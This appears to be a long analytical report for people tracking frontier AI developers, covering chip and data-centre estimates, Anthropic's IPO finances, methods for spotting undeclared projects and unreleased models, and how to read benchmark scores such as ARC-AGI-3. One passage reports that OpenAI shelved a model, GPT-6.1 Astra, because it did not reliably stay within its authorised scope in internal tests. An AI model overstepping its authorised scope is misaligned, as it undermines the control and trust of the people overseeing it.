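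Epoch had to use a rival's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Epoch therefore gives Anthropic's capacity a proportionally wider range than OpenAI's.

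Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google and Meta own, but they must largely guess how each company divides them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned almost 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that about 69% of them were installed and running, and that about 46% of those served Google DeepMind. Multiplying these figures gives Google DeepMind just under 1.6 million. The 46% figure is largely guesswork and could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta's advertising and recommendation systems use perhaps half of its chips. A tracker who credited Google DeepMind or Meta's AI laboratory with all of its parent's chips would therefore overstate its computing power by a factor of two or three.

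The table gives the latest values for the five largest American developers. The chip estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's compute spending is for the third quarter, calculated by subtracting the first-half total from the nine-month total in its accounts.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on compute | Chips in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Revenue per employee, May 2026 |
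|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50bn run rate, September 2026 | About $50bn planned for 2026 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | $6.5 million |
| Google DeepMind | No separate figure | No separate figure | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | No separate figure |
| Anthropic | $16.96bn in third quarter of 2026 | $9.9bn in the same quarter | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | $14 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | No separate figure | No separate figure | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | No separate figure |
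| SpaceXAI | SpaceX reports it together with the social network X | SpaceX reports it together with X | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | No separate figure |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody can say with confidence which had more computing power. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its owner has published chip counts for its main sites. Even for SpaceXAI, the documentation page gives 635,000 and the launch article gives 615,000, so a tracker should note which version of a dataset a figure comes from. The dataset does not yet include any Chinese developers.

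The chip estimates are almost a year old, and the companies are adding chips fast. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents available by the middle of 2026, nearly double its December figure, even after SpaceX had rented an entire site to Anthropic. Attributing that site to both companies would count its chips twice.

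### From a building to a training run

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers dataset, now called AI Data Centers, estimates the power, location and construction dates of large sites from satellite images and permits. The images can fill gaps in what a company reports. For example, SpaceX disclosed that it had 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity at the end of March 2026, but gave no figure for the previous December. Epoch estimated from satellite images that Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site near Memphis, still had only its first 110,000 chips in January. This method works for known sites, but finding hidden ones is harder.

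Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, at about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 drew less power in September 2026, about 946 megawatts according to Epoch's ranking that month, but had roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle uses Trainium2 chips, which perform fewer operations per watt than the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2.

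A tracker who knows a site's power can estimate the largest training run that would fit in it:

training compute = (power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds × share of the site

Utilisation is the proportion of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. The table applies the formula to Colossus 2.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 556 MW | 860 MW | 946 MW |
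| Power per chip, with its share of other equipment | 2,475 W | 2,090 W | 1,833 W |
| Number of chips | 225,000 | 411,000 | 516,000 |
| Top speed of a chip, operations per second | 5.0 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Share of the site used | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| **Training compute, FLOP** | **2 × 10^26** | **2.4 × 10^27** | **1.1 × 10^28** |

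The technical values come from Epoch AI. The 946 megawatts might be the power drawn by the computing equipment alone or by the whole site. Epoch assumes that a whole site draws between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much power as its computers, so the middle column divides by 1.1 and the low column by 1.7. A server with Nvidia's GB200 chips needs 1,833 watts per chip. Networking and other equipment add about 14%, but could add anywhere from 0 to 35%. Each GB200 performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, as many as 2.53 H100s.

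The other three factors are assumptions. Epoch does not estimate utilisation, and a developer that trains with 16-bit numbers gets only about half of the 8-bit speed, so the low value for utilisation is 15%. The length of the run is a guess unless the developer announces it. The share of the site used for the run is even harder to estimate, because SpaceX rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and SpaceXAI also needs chips to answer users and run experiments.

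In the middle column, 411,000 chips could perform about 2.1 × 10^21 operations per second at full speed, or 6.2 × 10^20 at 30% utilisation. At that lower rate, the whole site could perform 4.8 × 10^27 operations in ninety days (7.8 million seconds), and half of it could perform 2.4 × 10^27. The 411,000 chips equal 1.04 million H100s, slightly below Epoch's own estimate of 1.1 million for the site. But the two numbers share many of the same inputs, so the agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic.

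The high result is about 50 times the low one. That exaggerates the uncertainty, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their worst or all at their best. If the errors are independent, a tracker can combine them by expressing each as a logarithm, adding the squares and taking the square root. This narrows the range to roughly 8 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27, still a factor of six. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about utilisation and the share of the site, and better satellite photographs would not reduce it for either.

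The largest known training run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The Colossus 2 data center could probably support a run several times larger, but its size doesn't show whether SpaceXAI has attempted one.

### Anthropic's accounts

Outsiders had to estimate nearly everything about the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. A prospectus carries more legal risk than a remark to a reporter, but this one was a draft with many blanks, and Anthropic warned on the cover that the information could change. The company added third-quarter results on 2 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic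 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The filing allows a better estimate of how a leading developer divides its computing budget. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* worked through the figures for the first half of 2026:

- compute and infrastructure for all purposes: $8.95 billion
- serving paying customers: $2.38 billion
- free use of Claude: at most an estimated $0.64 billion
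- training, research and internal use: at least $5.93 billion, or 66%

The last figure is the first minus the second and third. It is a minimum because the estimate for free use is a maximum. In the first half of 2025 the equivalent share was about 52%, so Anthropic shifted its budget towards research even as its revenue grew 14-fold. The 66% covers training, experiments and the work that Anthropic's own staff do with Claude. The company manages its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it divides them between these uses.

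Converting the spending into a number of chips requires a rental price. Epoch AI used a price of about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour for Anthropic in 2024. At that price, the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 would rent about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for the whole quarter, almost twice the estimate for December 2025.

That is probably too many, because some of Anthropic's capacity cost more than the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that $5 billion of the quarter's spending went on short-term capacity, which costs more than capacity under long contracts. For comparison, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for chips that Epoch puts at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about $4.50 an hour for each. If Anthropic paid that price for its short-term capacity and $1.95 for the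 rest, its spending would have rented about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Prices vary enough to change the result by a third or more, so a rise in spending does not necessarily mean an equal rise in computing power.

### Commitments and accounting losses

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it spends now, but the total depends on which commitments are counted. Tom's Hardware reports minimum purchase commitments of $265.6 billion at the end of June, excluding equipment leases. Contracts signed after that added about $245 billion, bringing the total to about $511 billion. Tom's Hardware also added up every deal named in the IPO filing, including upper limits and estimates, and got $782–807 billion. Anthropic's amended filing gave $895.4 billion, with payments due as late as 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*.

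None of these totals measures the chips Anthropic has today, and Anthropic may not spend all the money. Its contract with SpaceXAI could be worth up to $120.5 billion, but after the first months of 2027 either company can end it with 90 days' notice. The most useful number for estimating next year's capacity is the $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September. That is 8% of the $895.4 billion total, but almost double the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. It may still be too low, since Anthropic can buy more short-term capacity to meet demand.

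The headline losses are even more misleading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares its lenders could claim, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

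The loss from running the business (the operating loss) was only $1.26 billion over the same nine months, and even that includes non-cash expenses, such as about $2 billion in the third quarter for Anthropic's donation programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. The share sale in November added to this, though existing holders sold some of the shares and kept the proceeds. A tracker who read the net loss as cash spent would have thought that Anthropic was running out of money when it had more than ever.

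### Resources and results

A developer's resources show what it can attempt but don't reliably predict what it will achieve. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power and had spent less than half as much on cloud computing that year. By September 2026, the two had similar revenue after adjusting for their accounting methods. Zhipu is a more extreme case, since it earns far less than either company but is only months behind the leaders in cyber-security ability.

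Meta's experience suggests that having many chips doesn't guarantee success. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s to make Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI group had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2024, 248,000 H100-equivalents against 209,000, though the ranges overlap. An observer who ranked developers by chips alone would probably have put Meta ahead of Anthropic.

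SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five developers in the table, but it carried out the largest known training run. Its rivals may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute, or they may have used more of their chips for experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than final training runs, so even a perfect estimate of one model's training compute would leave out much of the effort behind that model.

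The amount of computing needed for a given result also keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Last year's chips can therefore do more useful work this year. Revenue is not a reliable measure of this work either. Anthropic earned $0.40 for every dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so its sales grew much faster than its computing capacity.

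Estimates of resources can help rule out particular routes to AGI. Suppose a start-up has 10,000 H100-equivalents and uses all of them for training at 30% utilisation. In 90 days it could perform about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, less than a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Using as much compute as Grok 4 would take it more than two and a half years, by which time its rivals would have advanced further. A tracker can therefore reject a claim that the start-up will overtake them simply by training a larger model, even without seeing the model. The tracker cannot use the chip count alone to judge a claim that the start-up has a much more efficient method.

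## Looking for undeclared projects and unreleased models

Estimates of money, chips and staff cover only the organisations that a tracker already knows about, and public test scores mostly cover released models. A tracker could therefore miss somebody building a frontier model without announcing it, or a well-known developer using a better model internally than the one it sells. These two cases need different evidence. A satellite photograph might reveal a secret project, but it can't show which model a company is running in a known data centre.

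### What each source can reveal

An undeclared project using today's methods would need about 108,000 H100-equivalent chips to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days at 30% utilisation. The chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts and turn nearly all of it into heat, and buildings that get rid of that much heat are conspicuous.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a site can be before various search methods stop working. Its aim was to find out which parts of an international AI treaty governments could enforce, but outsiders can use many of the same methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assesses human sources such as whistleblowers. The table combines the two papers' findings with some judgement about what an ordinary tracker can do.

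| Source | What it can reveal | Size of project it can find | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and power equipment | About 10,000 H100-equivalents and above | Anyone |
| Grid data | A large, steady demand for electricity | About 10 megawatts and above, though the customer may be a factory | Utilities, and governments with their cooperation |
| Chip sales records | Who owns the chips, but seldom where they are | Hundreds of thousands of chips | Anyone, approximately |
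| Suppliers and permits | Addresses, generators and planned power | Mainly large sites | Anyone, where the records are public |
| Staff movements | The formation of a team | No fixed minimum | Anyone |
| Whistleblowers | A project's purpose and its models' abilities | No fixed minimum, but more people means more potential sources | Whoever the whistleblower tells |
| State intelligence | Potentially all of the above | Unknown to outsiders | Governments |

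Satellite images are a good place to start because trackers can use them without permission. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI often starts with a hint from another source. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

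The supply of satellite images no longer limits the search much. Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates that commercial satellites could together photograph every spot on Earth every few hours, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Some satellites also measure heat, which can show whether a site is running. But a hot data centre may have nothing to do with AI. SatVu (2025), a company that sells heat images, published one of a large data centre in Texas that belongs to a bitcoin-mining company.

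Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's, and detection becomes much harder.

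The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one published test, in which a program written by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

Because the limit is on power, the equivalent number of chips depends on how efficient they are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. At that ratio, 10 megawatts supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents, compared with about 11,600 for the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. A project that used Huawei's chips would therefore become visible at less than half the computing capacity of one that used those Nvidia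 chips.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can see that a customer draws 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Grid data can shorten a list of suspected sites, but other evidence is needed to show that a site is used for AI. Outsiders rarely see individual customers' records, though some grid operators announce large new connections.

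Suppliers and local officials can provide more details about a site. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need a permit, and the application often lists the number of generators and the power of each. Builders also like to advertise their work. Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in its annual impact report.

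### Sites and chips that nobody has traced

Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres covered sites with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but that figure is out of date. The catalogue began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

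Most of the other half is not secret. Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. It also warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Outsiders have little to check the catalogue against because, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based estimates privately.

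Sales records account for more of the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have at most roughly a million chips, which is still about nine times as many as a project needs to match Grok 4.

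The missing million chips might not exist, since an error of 5% in the estimated total of 20.2 million would account for them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and analysts' figures because chipmakers often don't publish exact numbers.

Governments could get much better figures from the chip factories. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. But they assume that governments can see production records and send inspectors, which a private tracker can't do.

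### People as sources

Finding a data centre doesn't show who uses it. Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden data centres from undeclared work in known ones, which only someone with inside knowledge is likely to reveal. Epoch AI often can't establish which AI company rents a site it has already measured.

Whistleblowers need no new technology and can report on almost anything, including what a model can do. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. State intelligence agencies can combine informants with intercepted communications and other sources, but their conclusions are hard for outsiders to verify. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that the existing ones need improvement.

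Leaks can reveal things that satellites can't see. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed his company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models. The article also considers Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Meituan is a Chinese company best known for food delivery, so it would be easy to leave off a list of AI developers.

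Staff movements are weaker evidence, but they might reveal a team too small to need a conspicuous building. If several specialists in training large models join the same little-known employer, that employer deserves a closer look. A halt in their publishing barely changes the odds that an undeclared project exists, because researchers at the leading companies also publish less than they used to.

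### What to conclude from finding nothing

If three independent sources each have a 50% chance of finding a project, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5%.

Real sources often miss the same projects. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent, but both become less reliable as a site gets smaller. If 30% of projects are too small for any of the three sources to find, each source must find five-sevenths of the larger ones to find 50% of all projects. If the sources miss larger projects independently, together they miss 0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)³ = 31.6% of all projects and find 68.4%. If they always missed the same projects, together they would find only 50%, the same as one source alone.

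A search that finds nothing should lower the estimated probability that a project exists, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find one. If there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is the chance of missing a real project. The table starts from a 20% probability that a project exists.

| Chance of finding a real project | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Probability that a project exists after finding nothing |
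|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 0.125 | 3.0% |
| 68.4% | 0.316 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 18.4% |

It is better to estimate large and small projects separately. Suppose the 20% consists of 5% for a project with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents and 15% for a much smaller one, and the search has an 87.5% chance of finding the large project but only a 10% chance of finding the small one. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a large project falls from 5% to 0.7%, but the probability of a small one only falls from 15% to 14.3%. The total is still 15%. A tracker could then be fairly confident that nobody was secretly outspending the leading developers, but would know little more about small teams with an unusually efficient method.

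### The cost of misjudging a rival

Several scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, later believed that it had not been cautious enough, largely because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) uses this history to warn against wrongly assuming a close race in AI. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere, and she argues that people who believe they are in a race will take risks they would otherwise reject.

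She also argues that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI. Her main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, whose release in January 2025 set off a fall in American technology shares and talk of a "Sputnik moment". Later analysis suggested that observers could have predicted its performance from existing trends. Many people therefore overreacted to R1, but their surprise also suggests they had underestimated DeepSeek beforehand.

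The evidence on hardware supports her better. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, even though the chips are catching up on paper. Memory is another constraint, as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and still 11 times as much in 2028.

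Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. A tracker working from the hardware gap would have expected Zhipu to lag by much more than six to seven months in cyber-security, though that figure comes from one model in one field. Chinese developers can also train on Western chips when they can get them.

Forecasters disagree about whether forecasts underestimate or overestimate China's AI capacity. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a Huawei computing system, one participant complained that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had almost ignored Chinese chip production. Another replied that Huawei's system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese companies. But the second participant also thought that China had a serious chance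 of overtaking the United States after 2030.

A tracker should therefore report the gaps in computing power and model ability as separate numbers. The source of an estimate matters too. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government to separate the people who assess rivals from those who build AI, because the builders could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. A tracker can reasonably suspect the same when a company warns about its competitors.

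### Models that developers have not released

Known developers can have more capable models than the ones they have released. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, using an unreleased model. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Someone tracking only released models would have missed this one, whether or not the proofs are correct.

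OpenAI also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers and public tests, but doesn't by itself stop the company from using it or applying what it learned from training it.

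Public evidence about unreleased models is patchy. OpenAI chose to publish one model's mathematics, so the manuscripts probably show that model at its best, while most of what the public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a fault. Judging how close either model is to AGI requires results across many kinds of task, which neither disclosure provides.

These two cases give only minimums for how many months the public record lags behind what developers have. By 6 October, one to five weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim, the model was still unreleased. It must have existed for some time before the claim, but outsiders can't tell how long. GPT-6.1 Astra was in internal tests by late September, before its planned release, and the decision to shelve it left the wait open-ended. An average lag based only on released models would be too short because it would leave out cases like this one.

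An allowance of two to six months seems reasonable, though it is a judgement. It changes comparisons between developers if they hold models back for different lengths of time. Zhipu's lag of about six and a half months is between released models. If the leading American developer keeps a model for three months before releasing it and Zhipu keeps one for a month, the gap between their best internal models is 6.5 + 3 − 1 = 8.5 months.

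Developers could narrow the lag by publishing more. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that they disclose information about their models' general capabilities and how far AI has automated their research. This would be a partial return to earlier practice. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail. But a company with valuable secrets and close competitors has good reasons to refuse.

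Governments can require reports instead. Under a 2023 executive order, American developers had to tell the government about plans to train models above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of certain safety tests, though they did not have to run any particular test. The order ended in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stricter rules for a government-run AGI project, with reports at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a capability on a set list.

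She found in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Korinek estimated, it doubles in 3.6 months, quadruples in 7.2 and grows sixfold in 9.3. A company that tests only after a sixfold increase could therefore leave the public with information nine months old, even if it published its results at once. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could see new models sooner, and could inform the public if they were free to report what they found.

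In the meantime, a tracker can start measuring the lag by recording three dates for each model: the earliest sign that it existed, the first published result and the public release. Shelved models should stay in the record with the release date left blank.

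## Reading and checking test scores

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score shows how well one system, with particular software and settings, did on one set of tasks. News reports often leave out those details and compare scores from different tests.

### A checklist for a score

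A tracker should answer seven questions before comparing a score with any other:

1. Which system took the test? Companies sometimes test a version that the public can't use. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering.
2. Which tasks did it attempt? Benchmarks have versions and subsets, often with almost identical names.
3. Which harness did the testers use? A harness is the software around the model during a test, and it supplies the prompts, tools and memory.
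4. How many attempts did the system have, and what did they cost? On SRE-Bench, a test of taking software apart to see how it works, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.
5. Who ran the test, and did they have an interest in the result?
6. Are the tasks sound, and were they new to the model? A faulty task can reject a correct answer. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can let a model succeed from memory.
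7. What do people score, and which people?

If two scores differ on several of these points, the gap between them is not a measure of how much better one model is.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of short computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation designed them to test how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of move, and must work out the rules and the goal. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

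The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an AI system takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first. The final score is the average over all the games.

A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that a system won 63% of its games. A system would get that score if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline. A system that matched the baseline on the first four levels of every game but failed the fifth would score 67%.

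The human baseline also needs careful reading. The foundation tested 486 members of the public, had ten people try each game, and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. It says on this basis that humans can solve 100% of the games, but an average person would do much worse. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

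AI systems began far below that. At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and in September Astra reached 62.7%. A tracker who extrapolated from the first two rounds would not have predicted these gains.

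The early scores may have been low partly because of the format. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of ARC-AGI-3's public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored only 0.40% on the private games. The comparison is rough because the public games are easier than the private ones, and some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text.

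### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize published two headline scores for Astra on the day of its release, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The table applies the checklist to both.

| Question | First score: 62.7% | Second score: 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra at high effort |
| Tasks | 55 private games | The same games |
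| Harness | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| Cost | $26,098, or about $475 a game | $18,817, or about $342 a game |
| Tester | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
| Tasks unseen? | Probably, with a small risk of leaks through earlier tests | The same |
| Human comparison | Action counts of people who finished each level | The same |

Apart from the effort setting, the harness is the only difference. The Standard harness shows the model each new frame and carries forward any notes the model writes, but discards its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI found in July that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move and gradually lost the record of what it had tried.

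The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, and when the conversation grows long, it replaces the older part with a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction).

How much the harness let Astra remember affected its scores more than the effort setting did. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings with each harness. With the Provider Adapter, scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the lowest came from the run with reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Oddly, Astra did better there with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

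OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with the change of harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. The correction takes three steps:

- apparent gap between Astra and Sol: 99.9 − 7.8 = 92.1 points
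- gap with the Standard harness for both: 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points
- part of the apparent gap due to the change of harness: 92.1 − 54.9 = 37.2 points, or 40%

Comparing both models with the Provider Adapter would be equally fair, but it would require a score for Sol on the private games. OpenAI tried the same two memory features with Sol on the public games, and they raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. If they raised its score on the private games by the same factor, Sol would score about 22%, and Astra's lead would be nearly 78 points. This is only a guess, because the private games are harder.

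ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information a player needs, and the model has to decide what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. OpenAI defends the other score by arguing that its models learn to work with retained reasoning and that its products use it, so a test without it gives a false picture of what customers get. The settings are not specific to these games, and any developer can turn them on. OpenAI could also have pointed out that the human testers kept their memories between moves.

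Both arguments are sound, because they concern different questions. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% is a better estimate of what OpenAI's whole system can do on this kind of task. Someone tracking organisations needs both kinds of figure, since a company that builds good memory software has made real progress. But they should compare the 99.9% only with scores that rivals achieved using their own adapters. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result separately on its leaderboard.

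Some harnesses deserve much less credit than the Provider Adapter. At the launch, the foundation described one that Duke University researchers had built around three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game but left it at 0.0% on a second. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the model could not find one for the others. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's average over 55 private games to almost 100%, which would be hard to do with tricks for particular games.

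### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. These times describe how much work a person would need to do, so they can't be used as a human score to compare with a model's percentage.

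The model can reason at length and run Python programs. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. It doesn't have to prove its answer, so a correct guess earns as much as a full solution.

When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on the original 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6%. This is close to saturation, when the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

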